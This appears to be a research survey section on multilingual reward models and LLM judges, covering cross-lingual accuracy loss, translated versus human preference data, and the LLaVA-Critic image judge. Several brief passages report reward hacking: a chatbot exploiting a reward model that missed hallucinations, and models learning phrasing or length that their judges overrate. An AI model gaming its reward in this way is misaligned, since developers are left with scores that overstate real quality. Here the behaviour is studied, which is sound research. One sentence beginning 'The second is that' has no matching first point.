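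*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models in English and 13 other languages. The models have 26 to 57 billion parameters, and their developers haven't disclosed the exact training data. The questions and correct answers come from existing benchmarks on subjects such as exam knowledge, reading, intent detection and toxicity. There are no preference pairs, so the results bear on reward models only indirectly. The advantage of this test is that 23,746 non-English items each match an English one. People translated or wrote 64% of these non-English items, and machines translated the rest.

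Every model lost accuracy in every language. The average loss was 3.5 points, ranging from 1.6 in Malay to 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but by almost nothing for identifying the topic of a text. The translated RewardBench had a similar split between obvious and subtle differences.

Confidence, the probability a model gives to its chosen option, fell by only 1.8 points on average. For Tamil, accuracy fell by an average of 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0. With those changes, a model that was well calibrated in English, with 90% accuracy and 90% average confidence, would have 82.2% accuracy and 85.0% confidence in Tamil, making it overconfident by 2.8 points.

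The difference matters when a developer uses a threshold to decide which answers to accept. Du and colleagues set a threshold for each model so that 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. Of 1,000 English answers, about 860 passed on average, and about 43 of those were wrong. With the same thresholds in Tamil, about 800 passed, and 80 of those were wrong. A separate threshold for Tamil restored 95% accuracy, but only 60% of answers passed. Setting that threshold requires labelled Tamil data. With 500 labelled items, the accuracy on new items was 94.8%.

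The size of the loss depended heavily on the underlying network. In Tamil, the eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. The weakness was there before anyone trained the networks to make decisions. Untuned Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 points in Tamil, and Google's untuned Gemma 4 lost 3.9. In the team's own training runs, replacing a third of the 24,000 English examples with Tamil ones cut Qwen3.8's loss from 19.6 points to 11.9, still well above Gemma's. A reward model built on either network probably starts with that network's strengths and weaknesses, although the study didn't test this.

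### Human translations are harder

The average loss was 4.1 points on human-translated items, compared with 3.5 on all items. In Swahili it was 8.8 points, compared with 7.3. In Tamil the loss was smaller on human-translated items, at 6.8 points, than on all items, because the two sets contain different tasks.

A controlled comparison gives stronger evidence. The team tested all 25 models on the same questions from two benchmarks, using both the human translation and a new one by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the model's translation in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On Belebele's reading questions, average accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.7%, compared with 98.8% in English. In Tamil, the loss shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2.

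This result suggests that careful human translation would lower scores on a test like the translated RewardBench. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translation stays closer to the English, which makes it easier for another model to process. The human translations might also contain more mistakes or be less literal, and these explanations can't be separated without native speakers answering the same questions. The team did not try Google Translate, which produced the translated RewardBench, so it remains unknown how far that test understates the loss, if it does.

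### One judge, two opposite rankings

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the ranking of languages depends on the test, because it runs the same judges on several tests. It compares Jev, a decision model that TypeSafe AI offers through a paid interface, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B.

The answer-checking test used 311 exam questions in 23 languages. Each judge saw a question with a proposed answer and had to accept or reject it. The wrong answers were the same in every language, and the score is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Jev scored 93.6% in English, 83.1% in Swahili and 74.9% in Yoruba. Qwen scored 21 points lower in Yoruba than in English, while GPT-6.1 scored only 4 points lower. Scores didn't always drop much in low-resource languages.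 Jev scored 92.9% in Albanian, which the data set also puts in its lowest resource group.

Jev's extra mistakes in low-resource languages came mostly from accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English. Qwen more often rejected correct answers. In training, a judge like Jev would reward false statements in Yoruba, while one like Qwen would withhold reward from true ones.

Liu and colleagues tested preferences on MENLO, a collection of human-rated answers in 47 language varieties, where English had no advantage. Jev averaged 74.1% over the American, Australian, British and Indian varieties of English, 74.6% over all 47, and 76.8% in Swahili. Qwen and GPT-6.1 also scored slightly lower on the English varieties than overall. With about 110 pairs per variety, most differences between single languages are noise, but an English advantage of 10 points over Swahili would very likely show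 up. In a test of spotting made-up content in summaries, also with human labels, English ranked eighth of ten languages for Jev, and Hindi, which led in *PRIMEAPE*, ranked last.

The exam questions and their answer key are the same in every language, so a lower score in Swahili must come from the judge or the translation. The human-rated tests measure agreement with a specific group of raters on a specific set of answers, and both can change with the language. A high score in Hindi may only mean that the Hindi pairs were easy to judge. The loss in languages such as Swahili, Tamil and Yoruba is therefore well established for questions with a fixed answer, though its size depends heavily on the judge. The ranking of English against Hindi or Spanish on human preferences depends on the raters and the answers they rated.

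Verdicts have varied between languages in every test that measured this. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. Five models averaged only about 0.3 across 25 languages and five tasks. On the exam questions, Qwen reached 0.63, Jev 0.81 and GPT-6.1 0.95. Newer judges may be more consistent, but it is also easier to be consistent when checking an exam answer than when judging the quality of a reply.

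Jev's confidence is also a weaker guide to accuracy on preferences than on exam answers. When Liu and colleagues kept only the verdicts to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.95, accuracy was 99.2% on exam answers and 86.7% on preference pairs. The filter discarded more than 60% of the verdicts in both cases. These figures pool all the languages, so they don't show whether the same cut-off would be reliable in Yoruba.

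## Does training on translated or multilingual preferences help?

A developer who wants a reward model for Korean has three options. The cheapest is to train on English preference pairs and hope that what the model learns carries over to Korean (*cross-lingual transfer*). Translating the English pairs into Korean costs a little more. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-5-chat to translate 3,000 English pairs into five languages, including Swahili and Bengali. The most expensive option is to pay Korean speakers to compare answers.

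In widely spoken languages, training only on English preferences, the cheapest option, works surprisingly well. Small reward models learned more from English pairs than from translations of the same pairs, though the difference nearly disappeared in a larger model. Training on data from many languages has improved verdicts by up to about three points over English-only training, but it is less clear that this leads to better chatbots.

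### English pairs or translations of them

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared these two options directly in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They translated about 86,000 pairs from five public English data sets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese with the translation model X-ALMA. For each of the five languages, including English, they trained one scalar reward model from Llama 3.2 3B and another from Qwen2.5 3B. An appendix adds the larger Qwen2.5 7B.

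The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench, which the team also translated. "Translated" means the model was trained on pairs in the test language.

| Test language | Llama 3B, translated | Llama 3B, English | Qwen 3B, translated | Qwen 3B, English | Qwen 7B, translated | Qwen 7B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
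| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 |

With the 3B models, English training won all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6 points. With the 7B model, its lead was about one point or less, and it lost in Spanish. The 7B model trained on Spanish pairs had the highest accuracy of the five versions in Spanish, Italian and Chinese. It averaged 77.0% over the four translated tests, compared with 76.0% for the English-trained version. These results from the largest model don't support Hong and colleagues' description of English as a "lingua franca" for reward models.

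Results also differed widely between sections of the test, which the averages don't show. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model scored 79.3% on Reasoning and the Chinese-trained one only 52.6%, but on Chat the English-trained model scored 54.7% and the Chinese-trained one 68.7%. The larger Qwen model was also weak on Chinese Chat after English training, scoring 55.0%, hardly better than guessing. Translated pairs would probably have been the better choice for a Chinese chat assistant. Without the Reasoning section, the lead of the English-trained 3B models shrinks to between 1.4 and 4.9 points in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and in Chinese they trail by 2 to 3 points.

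The English-trained 3B models scored over 95% on the Reasoning section in English but only about 75% in translation. In the translated RewardBench of Gureja and colleagues, the two best scalar models lost just 5 to 7 points on this section. Since the section is largely code and mathematics, the 20-point drop suggests that translation damaged some of the code or formulas in the test. X-ALMA may have damaged the training pairs in the same way, which would have given the models trained on translations worse examples, whatever the language. The paper doesn't test this.

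### Why might English transfer better?

Hong and colleagues have a different explanation, based on the network's internal state. They took passages that exist in all five languages and recorded the hidden state at the end of each version. For each passage they stacked the five vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which measure how strongly the vectors extend along each of five perpendicular directions. They then calculated the share of the largest one:

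f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

The value of f is 1 if all five vectors point the same way, and 0.2 if they have equal length and are at right angles to each other. A high value therefore means the network represents the five versions almost identically.

English-trained models stayed closest to the original network on this measure, and Korean-trained models moved furthest towards 1. The team argues that a multilingual network already represents useful distinctions between languages and tasks, and that training on non-English pairs erases some of them. Llama's representations collapsed more than Qwen's, and Llama lost more accuracy when trained on translations.

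This is a correlation across a handful of models, and badly translated training pairs could have caused both the collapse and the lower accuracy. It's also unclear whether a judge should keep the languages far apart, since giving the same verdict in Korean and English requires it to represent the same content similarly in at least some respects.

The study's other limits are its small models and its choice of languages. All four languages have plenty of text on the web, so a developer can't tell from the results whether English pairs would be enough for Swahili.

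### Translated examples or newly written ones

A developer can add other languages to English data instead of replacing it with a translation. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tried this with generative judges in *M-Prometheus*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on a set of English judging examples, each with written feedback and a score or choice. They then added French, Portuguese and Chinese examples, which were either machine translations of the English set or new examples that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote directly in those languages. The paper calls the new examples "natively multilingual", although a model wrote them. A further version added Greek and Hindi.

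| Training data | Translated RewardBench | *MM-Eval* | English RewardBench | Best-of-30 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 78.2 | 64.6 | 77.7 | 61.4 |
| English + 3 translated | 78.2 | 62.8 | 77.7 | 66.5 |
| English + 3 newly written | 76.9 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| English + 5 newly written | 77.6 | 66.2 | 78.8 | 66.1 |

The first three score columns show accuracy. For the last, each judge picked the best of 30 answers that a small language model generated in French, Chinese and Hindi. The column shows how often that pick would beat the model's ordinary answer.

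Translated examples beat newly written ones only on the translated test, and even there they did no better than English alone. On *MM-Eval*, which has more text written in each language, they lowered accuracy by almost 2 points. An earlier team had reported good results with Hercule, a judge trained on translations into six languages. Pombal and colleagues suspect that Hercule did well because it was also tested on translated text.

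Adding translated examples raised the best-of-30 win rate by 5 points, although accuracy stayed the same or fell on all three benchmarks. That gain is more than half of the improvement from the same number of newly written examples.

### Preferences from speakers of many languages

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) introduced one of the largest open sets of human preferences that includes languages other than English. It has 40,476 pairs, 8,063 of them in the multilingual part. The multilingual prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 17 models supplied the answers for the whole set. Three to five fluent speakers compared the two answers in each pair, with instructions to mark down answers in the wrong language. The researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and discarded pairs on which even those differed widely. Agreement between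 raters is high (a weighted kappa of 0.86), partly because of this filtering.

The multilingual part covers 13 languages unevenly. Chinese makes up 30%, or about 2,400 pairs. Korean, French and Spanish have about 10% each, and Indonesian has 2%, or about 170 pairs. Hindi, Arabic and all African languages are missing.

Wang and colleagues trained two scalar reward models from Llama 3.3 70B, one on the multilingual part of the data and one on the English parts, and tested both in English. The multilingual model scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%), where many of the wrong answers differ from the right ones by a small planted error. It scored lower on JudgeBench (69.4% against 73.7%), which has difficult questions on knowledge, logic, mathematics and code.

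The model trained on non-English pairs appears to judge English answers better because length affects its choices less. When the right and wrong answers were both concise, both models picked the right one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was a longer version, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English-trained model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one. Compared with the general English data, the multilingual data also had annotators from a different company, prompts from a different source, and answers about a third shorter. Any of these differences could have reduced the effect of length, so the result isn't evidence that training on other languages improves judgement.

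Only tests in other languages can show whether multilingual pairs help outside English. Anugraha and colleagues ran such tests on the English and multilingual versions of a 49-billion-parameter generative judge from the same project. The multilingual version scored 0.8 points higher on the translated RewardBench and on *MM-Eval*, but 1.2 points lower on IndoPref, a set of Indonesian pairs with human labels. These differences are small given the cost of hiring fluent speakers of 13 languages.

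Human data may be more useful for qualities that a translation can't capture. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had native speakers adapt prompts to 47 language varieties. One prompt asks how to request a second helping politely at a family gathering in a particular country. At least three people rated each pair of answers. Training Qwen3-4B on the ratings from all varieties raised its accuracy from 57.1% to 60.0%, with ties counted as a third verdict. Training it only on the English ratings lowered its accuracy.

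This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, but their experiment was much larger. *MENLO* has only about 100 training pairs per variety, so its English-only run used a few hundred examples at most, compared with their 86,000. Even a large set of American ratings can't teach a judge how Thai hosts expect guests to speak.

### How mR3 trains on 72 languages

Anugraha and colleagues built mR3, a family of open generative judges based on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They started with over three million examples from six public sources. Two of these contain human preferences: HelpSteer3 and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The others cover safety, exam questions, mathematics and Python programming.

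They reduced this to 100,000 examples in several steps:

1. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B judged each example three times: with instructions and reasoning in English, with translated instructions and English reasoning, and with both in the language of the example. The team kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct.
2. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B tried each remaining example five times. If it was right every time, the team discarded the example as too easy. This left 441,199.
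3. The team kept all the remaining examples from the four smaller sources and filled the rest with safety and exam questions, favouring the harder ones.

The Qwen models then learned to reproduce the larger model's reasoning and verdicts. The team tried ordering the examples randomly, English first, hardest first and easiest first, and chose easiest first because it worked best on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs. An example counted as easy if GPT-OSS-20B had usually judged it correctly, and among equally easy examples, shorter ones came first.

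The data covers 72 languages, but very unevenly. Eight high-resource languages make up 61% of it, while 22 languages, nearly all from the three lowest classes of the resource scale described earlier, have only 34 examples in total. About half of all examples are safety questions, and only 36% are human preferences.

A *rubric* is a statement of what each verdict means. In mR3's prompt, it comes after the task instructions and before the required output format, the user's question and the two answers. Under the rubric for a pair, choosing "Assistant A" means A is better overall on a list of factors in order of importance, such as safety, helpfulness, relevance and conciseness. A developer can change the factors without retraining the judge. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics for sources that had none, and the team used several wordings so that mR3 wouldn't depend on any one.

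mR3 can reason in English or in the language of the answers. English remained the more accurate choice after training, but reasoning in the other language improved most. It overtook the untrained Qwen models' reasoning in English. That makes it practical to give speakers of other languages an explanation they can read. Native speakers of 12 languages rated the factual accuracy of such explanations at 2.78 out of 3 for the 14B version of mR3 and 2.06 for the untrained model.

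The table compares the 14B version with its starting point, with larger judges, and with R3, an earlier judge that the same group trained only on English.

| Judge | Languages in judge training | Translated RewardBench | *MM-Eval* | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | no judge training | 88.5 | 84.3 | 73.2 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | English | 88.1 | 84.0 | 72.7 |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 72 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 74.1 |
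| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 13 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 68.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | no judge training | 89.1 | 85.0 | 72.2 |

On these tests, mR3 is slightly more accurate than its teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, at about a ninth of the size. GPT-OSS-120B was about a point ahead on separate tests of knowledge, mathematics and toxicity. Most of mR3's accuracy came from its base model, Qwen3-14B, since training added only 0.7 to 1.7 points. The 4B version gained more, 3.1 points on the translated RewardBench.

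After English-only training, R3 scored 1.3 points higher on the English RewardBench and slightly lower on all three tests in the table. This favours multilingual data, but R3 also trained on far fewer examples (4,000), so language isn't the only difference.

### Do better verdicts give better models?

Benchmark accuracy only partly predicts how much a reward model improves a language model. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar et al., 2024), the earliest study of reusing a reward model across languages, measured that improvement directly. It trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in six languages, then used each one to improve summaries in the other five, through either reinforcement learning or choosing the best of several drafts. Both methods generally helped. In a human evaluation that also covered chat, people preferred the improved model's output more than 70% of the time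 for the best language combinations.

Another approach is to translate the ratings into the target language and train a new reward model on them. In the best-of-several test, reusing the original reward model gave an average win rate of 58.8% over the 30 combinations of languages, and translating gave 57.5%, as judged by Google's PaLM 2. The gap is small, but reuse also requires training only one reward model for all languages.

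More surprisingly, a reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one trained on human ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a foreign reward model is harder to exploit. A Spanish chatbot in training will learn to use Spanish phrases that a Spanish reward model overrates, but it will hardly ever write the German phrases that a German reward model overrates. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because word counts alone explained almost as much of the variation in scores when a reward model judged another language (63%) as when it judged its own (65%).

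Hong and colleagues found a similar result when they used their reward models to choose training pairs for Qwen2.5 7B. The English-trained reward models led to chatbots at least as good as those from the translation-trained ones, with a tie in Chinese.

Accuracy is a poor guide when the choice is between different judges, though:

- The multilingual HelpSteer3 reward model beat the English one on RM-Bench, but the chatbot it trained was much worse. On Arena Hard, a test with difficult English requests, the score rose from 62.4 to 69.8 with the multilingual reward model and to 87.0 with the English one. Each run used prompts from its own reward model's training set, so the multilingual run practised on other languages and then took an English test. Nobody in that study checked how well the two chatbots wrote Korean.
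- Hercule scored 49% on *MM-Eval* and the 14B version of M-Prometheus scored 77%. At picking the best of 30 answers they were equally good, with win rates of 64.9% and 64.4%. Hercule's training covered only scoring single answers, so a test with pairs may underrate it.
- mR3 beat Nemotron-Multilingual-49B by almost 10 points on *MM-Eval*. When Anugraha and colleagues used each to tune the same 30-billion-parameter model, mR3 gave better results in knowledge and mathematics but slightly worse ones in chat, where the win rate over 23 languages was 45.2% with mR3 and 47.0% with Nemotron.

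Most of these chat results also relied on a language model to decide which chatbot was better, which is a further weakness. Whitehouse and colleagues tuned a chatbot using their trained 4B judge as the reward model, then had both human raters and a second trained judge grade it in ten languages. The second judge's grades rose by 0.86 on a five-point scale, while the human raters' grades rose by 0.36. People preferred the tuned chatbot by 56% to 35%, so the improvement was real but less than half as large as the judge's grades implied. Gains that other teams report from automatic judges may be inflated in the same way.

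### Tuning a model on its own answers

Zhang and colleagues used an English-trained reward model to tune multilingual models without collecting any preferences in other languages. Their method, CroCo, starts with 20,000 English prompts and translates them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The language model writes 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores them. The highest-scoring answer is used as the chosen answer, and the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average is used as the rejected answer. The language model then trains on these pairs with DPO.

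Suppose the 64 answers to a Danish prompt have an average score of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the best answer scores 15. The method pairs that answer with the one closest to 6, which is two standard deviations below the average. If the reward model scored all Danish text three points lower, the average would be 7 and the target 3, so the method would pick the same two answers. The reward model therefore only has to rank answers correctly within each language. In a version that mixes languages, the two answers in a pair can be in different languages, so scoring one language lower than another can change which answers are picked. The team checked that the mixing didn't simply make English the chosen language every time.

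The results were modest on a collection of reading, knowledge and language tests. EuroLLM-9B, a European model, improved in 10 of 14 settings (seven languages, each with single-language and mixed training), by at most 3.6 points. The smaller aya-3B improved in 7 of 14, and its scores never changed by more than 0.6 points. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the same models to imitate the translated answers in the original data set, usually made them worse, by up to 11.3 points.

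CroCo did better on open-ended questions. With a Qwen judge, both tuned models beat their original versions in all seven languages, with win rates of 54% to 66%. With a Mistral judge, EuroLLM still won in all seven, but aya-3B lost narrowly in Danish and English. EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when trained on each language separately. There was no human evaluation.

### Why results on translated data differ

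Results on translated preference data conflict less than they appear to, because the teams used translation differently. Hong and colleagues replaced English pairs with translated ones, and their 3B models became less accurate. Pombal and colleagues added translations to the English data, which raised M-Prometheus's best-of-30 win rate. For CroCo, Zhang and colleagues translated only the prompts and had the model write the answers itself, and this seems to have helped a little.

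Even for CroCo, the benefit of translation is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues compared translated prompts with the original English ones for EuroLLM in six languages. Translated prompts gave better results in four, by 4.3 points in Italian but by 0.4 points or less in the other three. Without Italian, the English prompts were slightly better on average.

The team argues that preference pairs are robust to translation errors because an error in both answers leaves their order unchanged, whereas a model that imitates a translated answer also learns its errors. This could explain why imitation did so much damage in their experiments. It can't be the whole explanation for reward models, because the Bradley-Terry loss also depends only on the difference between two answers, yet Hong's 3B models still did worse with translated pairs. An error in only one answer, such as a broken line of code, can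 make the label wrong.

A translated test can hide the harm done by unnatural phrasing in translated training data, because the test contains the same kind of phrasing. The size of the underlying network also seems to matter. Hong's 7B model did almost equally well with either kind of data, perhaps because its Spanish and Korean were already good enough for what it learned from English to carry over.

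That reasoning wouldn't hold for a language the network barely knows. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports on training language models directly with reinforcement learning in eleven languages, one at a time. Transfer between widely used languages was strong, and English often wasn't the best source. For instance, training in Bengali helped two Qwen3 models most in Chinese. In Swahili and Telugu, transfer was weaker and training in the language itself made more difference. Reward models may well follow the same pattern, but the comparisons of English and translated pairs haven't covered such languages. *MENLO* includes human-labelled pairs in Swahili, but only about 100 for training, and Whitehouse and colleagues didn't compare them with translated ones.

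## How does LLaVA-Critic learn to judge answers about images?

The judges described so far read only text. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) released LLaVA-Critic, which also reads images, along with its weights, code and training data. It can score one answer or pick the better of two, and it writes out its reasons. Most of the verdicts it learned from, and all of the reasons, came from OpenAI's models. It agrees with people almost as often as those models do, but it may also have picked up some of the models' preferences.

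### Two forerunners

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first open reward model of this kind, along with LLaVA-RLHF, the chatbot it was used to train. This scalar reward model is built on LLaVA and trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers, at a cost of about $3,000. The team told them to choose the answer with fewer *hallucinations*, meaning claims that the image doesn't support, and to consider helpfulness only if neither answer had any. In early experiments the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, and the chatbot learned to exploit this during training. The team then gave the reward model extra facts in text, such as five captions that people had written for the image.

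Prometheus-Vision (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a generative judge. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4V, OpenAI's first vision-language model, write 15,000 scoring rubrics, 150,000 answers of varying quality, and feedback with a score from 1 to 5 for each answer. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 to reproduce the feedback and scores. The judge can apply a user's rubric, but it only scores single answers. When Xiong and colleagues prompted it to compare two answers, it couldn't follow the instructions.

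### Where the 113,000 examples come from

LLaVA-Critic learned from both kinds of judgement. Its training set has about 113,000 examples on 46,000 images:

| Part | Examples | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 72,782 | GPT-4o |
| Pairs with a clear winner, from VLFeedback | 20,000 | GPT-4V |
| Tied pairs, from VLFeedback | 5,000 | GPT-4V |
| Pairs from LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | Human comparison |
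| Pairs from RLHF-V | 5,700 | Human correction of a model's answer |

For the single scores, Xiong and colleagues took questions from eight public data sets, which cover everyday photos, text in images, medical images and other subjects. The answers came from *VLFeedback* (2024), in which Li, Xie and colleagues collected answers from 12 vision-language models. Xiong and colleagues took the grading prompts from seven benchmarks that use a GPT model as the grader. They filled in each prompt with an image, a question and an answer, plus a reference answer from GPT-4o if the prompt required one. GPT-4o then returned a score and a justification.

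The verdict on each pair came from existing ratings or corrections. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V had rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. Xiong and colleagues took pairs whose average ratings differed by more than 0.6, and added ties in which both answers had the same rating on all three criteria. In the RLHF-V pairs, the better answer is one that a person had corrected by hand. People therefore supplied the verdicts for 15,100 examples, about 13% of the total.

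None of these pairs came with a suitable explanation, so the team gave GPT-4o each verdict and asked it to write the reasons. Explanations written this way can sound plausible even when the verdict is wrong.

### One score and one comparison

Xiong and colleagues illustrate the two formats with a photo of a toy train and a question about what specifics are visible in it. One answer describes a small train with four red cars travelling on a track in a park, with potted plants nearby.

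In the scoring format, this answer gets 85, which comes after a written justification. According to the justification, the answer is generally accurate and correctly mentions the four red cars, the park and the plants, but it describes the train as travelling when it is standing still, and it leaves out a building and a wooden fence.

In the comparison format, the same answer is paired with one that describes a six-car train. The four-car answer is judged better, mainly because of the number of cars but also because the other answer repeats itself. The explanation doesn't mention that both answers wrongly describe the train as travelling. A comparison only requires finding differences, so it can miss an error that both answers share, whereas a single score can penalise it.

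Training on both formats also worked better than training on either alone. On human-labeled pairs, a 7B critic trained only on single scores reached 66.4% accuracy, slightly above the 65.9% of one trained only on pairs. A critic trained on all the data reached 68.9%.

### A loss on the verdict and the reasons

The team started from LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model with 7 or 72 billion parameters, and trained each size for one pass through the data. The loss is the ordinary one for language models:

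loss = −Σ log p(token t | image, prompt, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens of the verdict and the reasons. The image, question, answers and grading criteria are input, so the model isn't trained to predict them.

Unlike in the Bradley-Terry loss, the verdict is only a small part of what the model has to get right. The explanation for the toy-train pair is about 90 words long, and only the letter B at the start identifies the winner. If every token counts equally, a critic can lower its loss considerably by learning to write like GPT-4o, without getting better at picking the winner.

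In the pairwise examples, the verdict also comes before the reasons. Because a language model writes from left to right, the explanation can't influence the verdict. Training on explanations may still help, since predicting "six cars is wrong" requires the network to compare the answers with the image. But the explanation may not describe how the critic reached its verdict.

### Agreement with GPT-4o and agreement with people

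Xiong and colleagues first checked how closely the critic's scores match GPT-4o's. They collected 14,174 answers from 13 models on seven benchmarks and computed the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The table's other columns compare each judge with people. WildVision is a website where users vote on answers about images, and MLLM-as-a-Judge is a benchmark that the team left out of training. Both accuracy columns exclude ties.

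| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4o | Accuracy on WildVision pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Correlation with people, unseen scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.364 | 64.0% | 55.0% | 0.151 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.732 | 72.2% | 68.9% | 0.314 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 0.634 | 70.8% | 70.1% | 0.287 |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 0.754 | 73.6% | 71.5% | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o | – | 73.4% | 73.6% | 0.439 |

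The small critic improved a lot on every measure, going from barely better than guessing on the unseen pairs to within 5 points of GPT-4o. The large critic gained only 1 to 3 points of accuracy, because its base model was already a fairly good judge. Its lead over GPT-4o on WildVision is too small to distinguish from sampling error, since the standard error on about 2,000 pairs is around 1 point.

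The critic's scores have a correlation of 0.732 with GPT-4o's, but this is a much easier target than agreement with people. The critic had trained on GPT-4o's scores under the same grading prompts, although with different images and questions. Part of the gain also came from learning to use the scale. Before training, LLaVA-OneVision often gave the same verdict, such as a 6 on one benchmark or a tie on another, and near-constant scores can't correlate well with anything. The 7B critic's scores have a correlation of only 0.314 with human scores on the unseen benchmark. GPT-4o reaches only 0.439 there, so even a perfect copy of it would often disagree with people.

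On the unseen benchmark, Prometheus-Vision's scores had a correlation of 0.213 with people's. When Xiong and colleagues trained a critic from the same base model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, it reached 0.228. Most of LLaVA-Critic's lead in scoring therefore comes from a newer base model rather than better judging data.

The second is that the benchmark's full test code wasn't public, so the team had to rebuild part of it. GPT-4V scored 71.7% on pairs in the rebuilt version, against 77.3% in the original publication. On pairs about charts, it scored 49.5% against 84.9%. The 7B critic also did worse than its base model on charts (48.8% against 54.3%), but the rebuilt test may be the cause, given how much GPT-4V's chart score differed from the original.

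### Labelling answers for DPO

The team also used LLaVA-Critic to produce preference pairs for training a chatbot with DPO. The chatbot was LLaVA-OneVision, the model that the critic itself was built on. Each round has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes five answers to each question about an image.
2. The critic compares the answers in all 20 ordered pairs, so each two answers meet twice, once in each order.
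3. The comparisons are added up into a total for each answer. The best answer becomes the chosen one and the worst the rejected one.
4. The chatbot trains on these pairs with DPO, and the updated chatbot writes the answers for the next round.

The team ran three rounds. If a_ij is the score that the critic gives answer j relative to answer i, the total for answer i is

r_i = Σ a_ki − Σ a_il

where the first sum covers the four comparisons in which i comes second, and the other sum the four in which it comes first. This removes a simple form of position bias. Suppose the critic adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes second. The bonus raises the first sum by 4b because answer i gets it each time, and raises the other sum by 4b because its opponents do. The two cancel. The method can't cancel a bias that varies from pair to pair, for example one that appears only when the answers are close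 in quality.

The table shows how the 7B chatbot scored after three rounds with different judges. LLaVA-in-the-Wild and WildVision-Bench test conversations about images, and MMHal-Bench penalises hallucinations. Higher scores are better on all three. LLaVA-in-the-Wild scores can exceed 100 because the benchmark compares answers with a reference.

| Judge that chose the pairs | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
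|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 90.7 | 54.0 | 3.19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 98.6 | 66.6 | 3.79 |
| LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 97.5 | 64.1 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 100.3 | 67.3 | 3.91 |
| GPT-4o | 100.6 | 67.1 | 3.79 |

LLaVA-Critic beat the LLaVA-RLHF reward model on five of six benchmarks with the 7B chatbot, by 1.3 to 3.2 points on the four image conversation tests, and on all six with the 72B chatbot. With the 7B chatbot, the older LLaVA-RLHF reward model did better on MMHal-Bench. It was trained on 10,000 human comparisons in which crowdworkers looked mainly for hallucinations, and these helped more in this case than LLaVA-Critic's larger set of general comparisons.

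Most of the improvement came without critic training, though. When LLaVA-OneVision judged its own answers without that training, it gained 7.9 points on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and 12.6 on WildVision-Bench. Critic training added another 1.7 and 0.7. The choice of judge mattered more for an older chatbot, LLaVA-1.5 7B. The LLaVA-RLHF reward model raised its LLaVA-in-the-Wild score only from 63.4 to 63.7, while LLaVA-Critic raised it to 73.5 with the same number of prompts.

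These results also call for caution because GPT models grade the benchmarks, and LLaVA-Critic learned from GPT-4o's verdicts under several of the same grading prompts. A chatbot trained on LLaVA-Critic's preferences is therefore being trained for GPT graders in particular. On MMBench and MMStar, multiple-choice tests that need no such grader, the 7B chatbot's scores changed by less than 1 point. The chatbots also seem to have learned to write longer answers. Asked about a parody of the Mona Lisa with a dog's face, the 72B model wrote one paragraph before DPO and six afterwards. No human evaluation shows whether people preferred the new answers.

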